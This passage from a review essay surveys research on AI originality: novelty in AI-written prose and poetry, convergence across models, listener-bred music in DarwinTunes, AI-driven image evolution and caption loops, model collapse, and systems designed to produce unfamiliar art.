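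Lu and colleagues speculate that language models resemble DJs, who blend existing tracks, while skilled authors resemble composers. One of their results complicates the analogy because it suggests that human writers also reuse a good deal. Phrases from about 13 web documents were enough to account for half the words in a typical machine text, compared with about 41 documents for a human one.

### Unusual wording and good writing

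Random words would have almost perfect n-gram novelty. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore took the harmonic mean of novelty and a quality score, which is low if either number is low. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

One study tested small open models whose training data anyone can search. Models with only basic training scored below human writing on average. But OLMo-7B-Instruct, which was also trained to follow instructions, beat the human examples at writing single lines of poetry. About 71% of its five-word sequences were absent from its training data, compared with 36% for the human lines. The quality scores were nearly equal. The human figure may be too low, since lines from published poems can appear in the training data. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the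 idea that a model must always reuse phrases more than people do.

The two studies differ on how training a model to please its users affects originality. In the Salieri study, this training lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that it made wording more original. They suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while the earlier study used the web at large. The writing tasks also differed, so the question is still open.

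*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 professional writers to evaluate unusual wording in passages, half from New Yorker fiction and half generated by two OLMo models. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria.

Unusual wording made the writers only slightly more likely to judge an expression creative. They did so in about 9% of judgments for the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, compared with about 7% of all judgments. Unusual wording misses most of what makes a phrase work. A writer praised a line from a New Yorker story, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", as vivid and foreboding, although it consists of common word sequences. GPT-5 wrote of someone who "said the morning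 blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is probably a new phrase but failed the test of fitting its context.

In OLMo's passages, but not in the human ones, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit. Saakyan and colleagues also tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, and found that the odds of a writer judging an expression creative were about half those for human text. Ten passages are too few for a precise figure, and the New Yorker is a demanding standard.

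Professional readers are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to judge writing instead. Padmakumar and colleagues did this, and the model's scores agreed only moderately with people's. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model scoring stories without being told who wrote them strongly favoured AI-written ones, unlike human judges. If models also chose which writing to keep, they might keep more of what models already write.

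### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested imitation directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

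The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete works, except for the excerpts that the contestants had to imitate. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the excerpt.

Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompting are approximate conversions from the reported odds ratios.

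| Readers | Closer to the author's style: prompted | Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned | Better written: prompted | Better written: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more lopsided preferences among experts. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after it was fine-tuned. In later interviews, some of these writers said that discovering they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste.

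Much of what the experts disliked in the prompted passages seems to have been a chatbot's default style, including its clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Audits that rely on prompting may therefore measure a chatbot's default style more than the range of prose the underlying model could learn to write.

The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the authors' own, so the models weren't reproducing memorized text. However, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also bring out verbatim recall of copyrighted books. Under Liang and Lu's counterfactual test, an imitation can depend on an author's books without copying a sentence from them.

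A preference for a good imitation is weak evidence of novelty. The original author had already decided what each passage would contain, and the question about style favored closeness to existing books, so a contestant who had invented a new way of writing would have lost. The result confirms, for short passages of prose, Loukides's expectation that a machine could imitate an artist whose work it was trained on. To test whether it could produce the same style without that training, researchers would have to keep the author's books, and everything influenced by them, out of the training data.

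The question about quality is more informative, because readers could follow their own taste. But they were comparing imitations with one another. The human contestants imitated an author's voice from 20 excerpts, while the model was trained on everything that author had published. Nobody compared the model's writing with Atwood's, or with the contestants' own best work.

The experiment is also relevant to whether audiences can take over the choosing. General readers gave no sign of rejecting skilful imitation. They favoured the fine-tuned passages even more than the experts did, although they barely agreed with one another about individual passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that readers might choose differently if they knew which passages came from AI, and Bown's remarks about the backstory of music suggest the same.

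### Repetition within and across models

Most people type a request and accept the output, without fine-tuning a model on an author's collected works. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They measured how alike two answers were by cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used for music.

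In 79% of cases, answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers by different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, their plotted answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

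Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between a fifth and a third of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't account for all of the convergence. In the current version of the original study, Jiang and colleagues also note that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline.

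The reanalysis did not support the two clusters. In the reanalysed answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, and there were many rarer images. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it, so it is unclear whether the river's frequency is even stronger evidence of repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure people's choices with a small online survey, but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

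They also tested other prompts. The most effective ones, such as one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, lowered the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35% but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

### Fiction and poetry from 2026

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, by D K and Hatzel (2026), adds the missing comparison with human fiction. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. They chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers were unlikely to have read one another's work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote stories from the same prompts. Judges read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot.

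When a model wrote the reference and people chose between a human's story and one by a different model, they picked the model's story 91% of the time. When a human wrote the reference, they still picked the model's story over the human's 73% of the time. Only 11 comparisons were of this second kind, but an automatic method that covered the whole collection gave a figure of about 69%.

D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on an average story. If four people's stories were plotted by similarity at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, each would be 2 or 2.8 away from the others. A program that always wrote the story at the centre would be only 1.4 away from each, so its story would resemble each person's more than theirs resemble one another, even though its output had no variety. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible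 helped only a little.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied published fiction instead of amateur fiction, and at a much larger scale. They used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write a story from each prompt. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the five models, then recorded 304 features of each story, such as whether the plot jumps about in time. The narrator explained the theme outright in 77% of AI stories, compared with 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones.

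The researchers measured each story's rarity by its average distance from the 25 stories most like it. About 25% of the human stories fell into the rarest tenth of the collection, compared with 7% of the AI stories. The gap may be exaggerated because the collection has five AI stories for every human one, so a typical AI story has more potential neighbours. But the human stories were also about a fifth more spread out around their own average.

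The same imbalance matters for the counterclaim that machines can supply material for others to select. An individual AI story was much less likely to be rare than a human one, but there were so many AI stories that they still made up nearly 60% of the rarest tenth and about half of the rarest hundredth. Somebody looking for odd plots could have found thousands among the AI stories. Russell and colleagues didn't test whether those stories were good, and a plot that is rare among 61,608 stories may still have been used before elsewhere.

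Newer models also have a recognizable style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies' models are evidently not interchangeable, even if their plots overlap a lot. But being recognizable doesn't make a writer unoriginal. Hemingway's style is easy to recognize, and Claude Fable 5.2 also identified the people who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of conference papers.

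Results for poetry are more favourable to AI. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which experts coached a language model through feedback, without retraining it. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human, which is no better than guessing. A commercial publisher later released a collection of the model's poems.

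Guidance also helped GPT-5.2 with Korean poetry. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students of Korean literature ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work, with two points for first place and one for second. On average, each student gave 49 points to the human poems, 45 to the guided AI poems and 26 to the unguided ones. Guidance made the AI poems seem more human in both experiments, but neither experiment measured originality. The workshop poems also partly reflect the taste of the experts, who spent months deciding what was worth keeping.

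### From text to music

Some of these findings probably also apply to music. A system can easily produce unusual material that doesn't work, and its default output may be less varied than what it can produce. Fine-tuning on one musician's catalogue might do for songs what it did for prose, although none of these studies tested this.

Searching for short sequences works less well for melodies than for text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so a match is usually not a coincidence. A five-note melody has four steps between notes. If we ignore rhythm, key and octave, each step can take only twelve values, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible melodies. A large archive of tunes probably contains nearly all the singable ones. A useful test for melodies therefore needs longer sequences, or rhythm as well as pitch.

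Even a perfect search for matching notes would miss much of what can be new in a recording. When Jimi Hendrix played "The Star-Spangled Banner" at Woodstock in 1969, the tune was nearly two hundred years old, so a program comparing melodies would have found a copy. But his performance had feedback and distortion that no earlier version had. Prose has no real equivalent, because changing how a sentence is printed doesn't change the sentence.

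Expert judgment is harder to organize for music than for writing. A professional writer can mark one phrase and explain why it fails, but someone judging a recording hears the composition, performance and production at once. A musical version of the imitation contest would have to use the same singer for every contestant, or the judges might choose the voice instead of the song.

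## Experiments in which music and images evolve without artists

A handful of experiments remove the artist and let music or pictures change over many rounds. They can show what happens when each generated work leads to the next, which audits can't do because they examine works requested one at a time. When human listeners made the selections, random sounds became danceable music within a few hundred rounds, although it wasn't a new kind of music. When AI models selected images, they built up a less varied collection than people had. Without any selection, pictures drifted towards lighthouses and cathedrals. The experiments give much stronger evidence that music can develop without composers than that music or images can develop without people.

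### Music bred by listeners

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, wanted to know how much listeners could achieve by their choices alone. Their program, DarwinTunes, maintains a population of 100 eight-second loops of synthetic sound. MacCallum told Inside Science that real instruments might have affected the votes, since some people hate accordions. A piece of computer code specifies each loop, and the program breeds new loops as follows:

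1. Two random loops, nicknamed Adam and Eve, and their descendants breed for 100 generations with no human choice, which produces a varied starting population.
2. Visitors to a website hear loops in random order and rate each on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings.
3. Once 20 loops have ratings, the program discards the ten least popular and pairs up the ten most popular.
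4. Each pair has four offspring, whose code is a random mixture of the parents' code with some random mutations. These 20 offspring replace the parents and the rejects.

Each such round counts as one generation and replaces a fifth of the population. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, the experiment produced 50,480 loops over 2,513 generations, and 6,931 people gave 85,533 ratings. On average, each loop received fewer than two ratings and each listener gave about twelve, so the selection was fairly rough. It was also slow, because one person would need almost eight days without a break to hear a loop for every rating.

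To find out whether the music had improved, the researchers drew 2,000 loops at random from all generations and had listeners rate them without knowing which generation they came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Software measured how clearly each loop formed recognizable chords and how complex its rhythm was, and both measures rose and levelled off at about the same time as appeal.

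The most important part of the design is a control population that bred without ratings. Its loops were mixed and mutated at random in the same way, but by generation 100 their chords were much less clear and their rhythms much less complex than in the selected loops. So the change in the music came largely from the listeners' choices. Armand Leroi, a co-author, put this in grander terms when he said "a million choices is a million creative acts" in Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012).

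### Why the improvement stopped

MacCallum and colleagues analysed the plateau with the Price equation, a general description of evolution that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. If z is a loop's appeal, w the number of its offspring and δ the average difference in appeal between those offspring and the loop itself, the change in average appeal from parents' to offspring's generation is

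Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · δ) / w̄

where a bar means an average. The first term measures how strongly listeners favour appealing loops, and the second how much appeal the loops gain or lose in reproduction.

Suppose that 20 loops have an average appeal of 3.0 and that the ten chosen as parents average 3.4. Selection then raises the average by 0.4. If the offspring average 3.3, imperfect copying lowers the average by 0.1 and the music improves by 0.3. If the offspring average only 3.0, imperfect copying lowers it by 0.4 and the music doesn't improve, even though the listeners are as choosy as before.

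The researchers found roughly this second case. Offspring of the later loops had become too different from their parents. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the loops grew more complex, random mixing broke up good combinations, so that one offspring might get two basslines and another might get two tunes. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* adds another possibility, that mutations easily damage pleasing musical structures.

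The researchers also estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would please listeners most, and found that the loops had not reached it. An estimate from two features can't be precise, but it is evidence against the idea that the music stopped changing because listeners already had what they wanted. The plateau seems to come from how the program copied loops, not from the absence of composers as such. A band that borrows a riff normally keeps it whole. MacCallum's team later changed the program to mix like with like, which should protect good combinations.

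### What the listeners and designers brought with them

DarwinTunes had no training data, which in one respect makes it a harder test than the one Loukides proposed. But its listeners had already learned from existing music. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, observed that the chords and rhythms moved towards those of Western popular music. Leroi thought the later loops sounded like electronic dance music, and joked to Scientific American that the voters might be "a whole lot of little ravers". The music was new to the program but resembled styles that already existed, and human artists had probably shaped the taste that selected it.

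Listeners rated how much they liked each loop, not how interesting or unfamiliar it was. The music might have evolved differently if they had been asked to pick the strangest loop they could tolerate. The experiment also measured only change within a population of loops and didn't test whether musicians or fans would build on them.

In New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*, the composer Joan Arnau Pàmies complains that every loop is in 4/4 time at the same tempo and that most share a pitch centre. He heard changes mostly in texture and timbre, and doubted that he could tell more evolved loops from less evolved ones. He also argues that composers have long used procedures whose outcome they couldn't foresee, as John Cage did with chance operations in the 1950s. By that standard, MacCallum and colleagues were the composers of DarwinTunes.

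This is a fair point about metre and tempo, which voting could not have changed. In Boden's terms, the listeners explored a space the designers laid out. But the point doesn't explain the difference between the selected loops and the control loops, because both had the same designers.

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber make a more fundamental objection. Mutations in DarwinTunes are rare and random, roughly as in genetics, whereas people who pass on a tune change it often and in particular directions. The more frequent and less random these changes are, the less the outcome depends on selection. Real musicians also transform material on purpose, as the guitarists in Bryant and Smaldino's history of distortion did. According to Scientific American, MacCallum and colleagues accept that composers and performers contribute a great deal to the development of real music. Their experiment shows that listeners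 can turn noise into music when nobody is composing, but it doesn't establish how much listeners contribute outside the experiment.

### Melodies that change as people sing them

Music can also acquire structure without an audience choosing between melodies. *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution* (Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) followed 3,424 melodies through a musical version of the telephone game. One person hears a melody and sings it back, a program extracts the pitches from the recording and turns them into a clean synthetic melody, and the next person hears that.

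*Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025) uses the same method and describes the starting point in detail. A program picks each note at random from a range of 30 semitones, with no scale or rule of music theory, so any musical structure that later appears has to come from the singers. Each tone lasts 0.55 seconds and is followed by a quarter of a second of silence.

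Anglada-Tort and colleagues attribute the structure that appeared to biases in what people can sing, remember and recognize from their own culture, and they found that social factors could strengthen or weaken these biases. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber cite a similar result for language, where invented languages acquired basic properties of real ones as people learned them from one another. Sinclair and colleagues point to an experiment in which copied drum patterns quickly moved towards rhythms common across the world's music.

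Researchers use the term "attractors" for the forms that such chains approach. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) explains that if attractors exist, very different starting points should lead to similar results. Human copying chains also converge in this way, so convergence in a chain of AI systems doesn't by itself show that machines lack something people have. But the human and AI chains end up at different forms, and a melody that many people can remember and sing is useful to a culture in a way that an average stock photograph may not be.

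The singers in these experiments were not trying to compose, but their mistakes introduced some of the variation that a composer would. Music without artists would therefore still have a human source of variation, as long as people sing, hum and misremember tunes.

### AI models as the choosers

DarwinTunes had no composer, but people still chose which music they preferred. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human choosers with AI models and used images instead of music. It rebuilt Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Picbreeder's users picked images they liked from a small set, and the site produced random variations on them. After some rounds, the user published one image, which other users could then use as a starting point.

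Each image comes from a small neural network that calculates a pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre, and mutations change this network. In the new version, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at 15 images at a time, chose one or more as parents and published a result after 20 rounds. It was free to follow its own preferences. Fresh copies of the model rated the published images, and later sessions could build on any of the 100 images shown from the archive. Every experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times with different random starts.

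The researchers used three main measures, and higher is better on all of them. The first is how closely the archive's best matches resemble 1,824 everyday things, such as animals and tools. The other two are how varied the images are in appearance and how varied their written captions are in content.

| Who chose | Recognizable things | Variety of appearance | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
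| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One AI model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One AI model, with about a quarter of its choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| One AI model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model made images more recognizable, closing about three-quarters of the gap between random and human choice, but it added almost nothing to their variety. Its archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone, and it repeatedly started from the same few images.

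People also made larger leaps between images than the model did. In one lineage that people evolved, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. A person who sees a car in a picture of a frog has noticed a possibility that no rule for making better frogs would have uncovered.

Replacing some of the model's choices with random ones increased variety, though too much randomness made the images less sharp. Giving each session one of 1,000 invented personalities seemed to work even better, and variety of content then matched that of the human archive. But 10–20% of those archives consisted of noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. These patterns scored highest for variety of content, so part of the apparent success came from an error in the measure. With only ten personalities, each kept to its own part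 of the archive. One personality, searching for the red of terracotta clay, produced many nearly identical red squares.

The comparison between people and models is good evidence that a culture keeps a narrower range of images when models choose them, at least with their default tastes. It changes who chooses while keeping the way images vary almost the same. More capable models might not solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and focused more on perfecting one image. However, a crowd of people was always likely to choose a wider variety of images than one model, and the human figures come from a single history that nobody can rerun.

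### Pictures described and redrawn a hundred times

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) also removed the choosing. In their loop, the AI image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture from a text, and LLaVA, a model that interprets pictures, describes the result in at most 50 words. That description becomes the text for the next picture.

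The researchers prepared 100 starting texts and made them as different from one another as possible. A language model wrote scenes from random words, and a program then spent 2,000 steps replacing the least unusual text with a more unusual one. The researchers ran each text through the loop for 100 rounds at each of seven randomness settings, which gave 700 chains. The settings affected only the descriptions, because the image generator stayed on its defaults.

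One chain began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room in red. After 100 steps, the final descriptions were at an average cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting texts. The starting texts were about 0.90 apart from one another, so a chain's final description was almost unrelated to its starting text.

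The chains also became alike. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step larger but led to the same kinds of picture. Most chains had stopped changing much after about 20 steps. In a few informal runs of 1,000 steps, the pictures mostly kept the same motif but occasionally jumped to another.

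To check that the result didn't depend on two particular models, the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models and ran each pair from 40 starting texts. The pictures again converged on groups of similar images, which differed slightly between pairs. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator. This suggests that much of the drift happens when a model describes a picture in words.

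The convergence looks real, but the number 12 is less certain. The method can sort texts into any number of groups, so researchers use a rule of thumb to choose the point beyond which extra groups help little. Analyzing each randomness setting separately gave roughly 15 to 20 groups. The combined collection includes all those texts, so it can't contain fewer real motifs. Hintze and colleagues explain the lower number by overlap between settings, but overlap would only keep the number from rising, not lower it. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals".

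The more serious problem is that the models only had to describe and reproduce pictures, not invent anything. A person who redrew a picture from a 50-word description a hundred times would lose the original too, and no image could preserve the first sentence of a novel about a fragile peace deal. The instruction to describe pictures in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged dramatic skies. No step in the loop selected interesting pictures over dull ones, so an unusual image was no more likely to survive than a cliché.

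The models were also far from the newest when the study appeared. The researchers varied the models' randomness but didn't test whether better models converge less. Hintze and colleagues compare their chains with human ones, in which stories and drawings drift towards what people already expect. They think interaction between people helps preserve variety, and that its absence may explain why the AI chains converged so strongly.

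In the Fortune (2026) essay, Elgammal interprets this experiment as evidence that AI systems by default compress meaning towards the familiar. That fairly describes the default behaviour of this loop, but the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen when a person uses one of these models for a single picture, or when an audience rejects the lighthouses.

Other loops behave similarly in some respects. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), chains that started from photographs of toilets or fire hydrants had mostly lost their subject by the tenth round, while people, trains and apples were better preserved. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that successive outputs of such a loop quickly become very similar. But AI loops don't necessarily converge. *Markovian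 Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies texts that a fixed model repeatedly rewrites, finds nothing in the mathematics of these chains that rules out an increase in variety.

A loop of this kind can be a work of art. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) compares AI loops to a piece by the composer Alvin Lucier, who recorded himself speaking, played the tape into a room and recorded the result, repeating this until the room's resonances drowned out the words. The process converged as reliably as the lighthouses did, and Lucier contributed the idea that people might want to listen to it.

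### Model collapse

Hintze's result differs from model collapse, though people often cite the two together. The models in Hintze's loop stay fixed while the pictures change. Model collapse happens when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training makes rare kinds of material disappear and later models drift towards degraded versions of the original data.

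Chance alone can produce part of this effect. Suppose that one track in 1,000 uses a hurdy-gurdy, and that each new model is trained on 1,000 tracks by the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The probability that the first set of tracks contains no hurdy-gurdy is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a model trained without the instrument won't bring it back. After ten generations, the probability that the instrument has disappeared is about 84%.

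With a million tracks per generation, the hurdy-gurdy would almost certainly survive, and only features about a thousand times rarer would face the same risk of disappearing. Experimental music has many features that rare. Nakamura and Kaneko's model shows how listeners who reward novelty could counteract this loss, but ordinary retraining doesn't include such listeners.

Researchers dispute how fast collapse happens in practice. In earlier experiments, language models repeated phrases within ten generations or, in one case, produced output that shrank to a handful of distinct strings. *Break Step* (2026) attributes much of the fast loss in experiments like these to reused random seeds. A seed is the number a program starts from when it draws random numbers. If researchers reuse the same seed, the same accidents recur throughout a batch and in every generation.

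The study retrained a small language model for three generations, each time on 2,100 of its own texts. All seven versions of the model lost variety quickly when the seed was reused and kept it when the seeds were independent. Three generations are too few to rule out slow losses like that of the hurdy-gurdy. But the result means that the most dramatic examples of collapse may be due more to how researchers set up the loop than to learning from AI output.

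*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reviews studies on preventing collapse. In diffusion models, including a large enough share of human data in each round of training avoided it. Keeping all earlier data together with the human originals greatly reduced it. The paper addresses the harder case, in which nobody knows which texts people wrote, and proposes using a detector of machine text to decide what to train on.

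*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that image models retrained only on generated pictures shift from producing new pictures to memorizing their training data. Keeping the original images helped, and carefully selecting which generated images to train on helped further. The paper also cites studies in which even a small fraction of synthetic data harmed models, so these remedies may not work equally well in every case. *ForTIFAI* (2025) instead changes the mathematical goal of training. It notes that its test had a single model learning from its own output, whereas the web contains the output of many models. Some models might restore what others lose, although Jiang and colleagues found that different models give quite similar answers.

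Collapse is not a strong argument that culture would stop without human artists. If every artist retired tomorrow, models could still train on the existing archives. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on the use of collapse in art, notes that researchers have seen it mainly in experiments. The remedies are limited, however, because old human works preserve the variety a culture already had but don't add to it.

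### Closed loops in music

No one seems to have run a musical version of Hintze's experiment, with music passing back and forth between models for a hundred rounds. The closest published work is on improving music generators, and it runs for only a few rounds.

*TuneJury* (2026) describes a program that scores generated music by how well people are likely to receive it. In one experiment, a generator produced 900 candidate tracks, the program kept the highest-scoring tenth, and the generator trained on those. This is similar to DarwinTunes, but with a program instead of people judging the music. One round helped, but in the settings the researchers tried, continuing for two more rounds gave worse results than stopping after one. They concluded that repeating the process does harm unless something explicitly preserves diversity, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

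Choosing without retraining had a different effect. When the program picked the track it rated highest from 32 candidates instead of 8 or 16, the chosen tracks from two generators moved further from a collection of human recordings. They also became more varied, although the researchers had suspected they were more alike. So selection by a program doesn't always narrow the range of music. These results don't show whether the tracks were worth hearing.

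*Libretto* (2026) lets language models write scores, check them against rules for structure and copying, and repair their own mistakes. Up to three rounds of repair raised the share of acceptable complete pieces from 62% to 94%. In another test, showing a model examples of human music raised that share from 25% to 75%. The loop rewards pieces that hold together and fit their context, so it makes weak composers more competent, but it doesn't reward competent ones for being more adventurous.

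In an informal test in June 2024, Johnston (2024, *AI music fed to AI music generator*) fed tracks from the song generator Suno back into Suno. Its continuations usually imitated the style of his uploads, with little variation. When he remixed several kinds of music together before uploading them, the results were sometimes more experimental. This is one artist's impression, and his remixing between rounds meant that a human was still part of the loop. The results are consistent with the other experiments on where the variety came from.

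### What each experiment removed

| Experiment | What makes changes | What chooses | New material from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarwinTunes | Random mixing and mutation | Listeners | None | Noise becomes dance music, then a plateau |
| DarwinTunes control | Random mixing and mutation | Nothing | None | Much less musical structure |
| Singing chains | Singers' errors | Nothing | None | Random notes acquire structure |
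| Picbreeder with AI | Random mutation | AI models | Fresh random images | Recognizable pictures, many near-duplicates |
| Hintze and colleagues | AI models | Nothing | None | Stock images |
| Retraining on AI output | AI models | Nothing, or a filter | None, or human works | Rare features disappear, less so with human works |
| *TuneJury* | An AI model | A scoring program | None | One round helps, more rounds hurt |

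Hintze and colleagues removed human makers, human choosers and new material all at once, so we can't tell from their result which removal produced the lighthouses. The DarwinTunes control and the Picbreeder experiment better isolate the effect of human selection, which was large in both. Even random mutation supplied enough variation for real change when people did the selecting.

None of these experiments had thousands of listeners choose among tracks from a current music generator, then trained later models on the tracks they kept. Such an experiment would most closely resemble a streaming service full of generated tracks. The generator would be far better at making music than random mutation, but it would also start much closer to existing music.

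## Systems designed to produce unfamiliar work

Most of the models discussed so far learned to resemble their training data, so their output mostly does. A few researchers have instead designed systems to produce unfamiliar work. Some of these systems repeat themselves less than ordinary models, and one chose ideas that raters found about as original as art students' ideas. But none of this research has shown that a system made something unprecedented that people then built on. In mathematics, where a computer can check the result, AI has already produced ideas that specialists find entirely strange.

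### A penalty for fitting a known style

Elgammal's belief that novelty needs a built-in incentive goes back to an experiment with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator made up of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures without access to any paintings, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real paintings. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its pictures as real, so the generator learns to imitate.

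*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) trained its generator on two signals from the discriminator, which also learned to sort about 76,000 paintings into 25 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism and Pop Art. The generator was rewarded when the discriminator accepted a picture as art and penalized when the discriminator could confidently name its style. The penalty was smallest when all 25 styles seemed equally likely. The idea came from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who thought that audiences tire of any style and that artists respond by changing it no more than they need to.

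Online raters attributed the system's pictures to a human artist 53% of the time, compared with 41% for paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair. This is weak evidence of novelty because, as Elgammal and colleagues point out, a system that copied human art perfectly would score even higher. In a more relevant test, art history students compared the system's pictures with those from a version without the style penalty, and judged the system's pictures more novel 59% of the time (chance would be 50%).

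That effect is modest, and the penalty favors ambiguous images, which aren't necessarily novel. A picture halfway between Impressionism and Cubism would be hard for the discriminator to classify, but it would only be a blend of the two styles.

### Ideas that fit together but rarely meet

A system that looks for unusual combinations has to know which ideas go together, but it usually learns this from the same works that teach it what is customary. Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge by training two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their method has five steps:

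1. A program labels each painting in a large online collection with the ten concepts that fit it best, from a list of 3,500 such as "carrot", "machinery" and "ukiyo-e" (a Japanese print style).
2. The coherence model learns from lists of concepts that occur in the same painting.
3. The context model learns from lists of concepts that occur anywhere in the same artist's work, even if the artist never put them in one painting.
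4. The coherence model proposes 256 combinations, and both models rank them from most to least likely.
5. The sampler picks the combination with the highest score.

If C is a combination's rank for coherence and T its rank for typicality, the score is

0.15 × (256 − C) − 0.85 × (256 − T)

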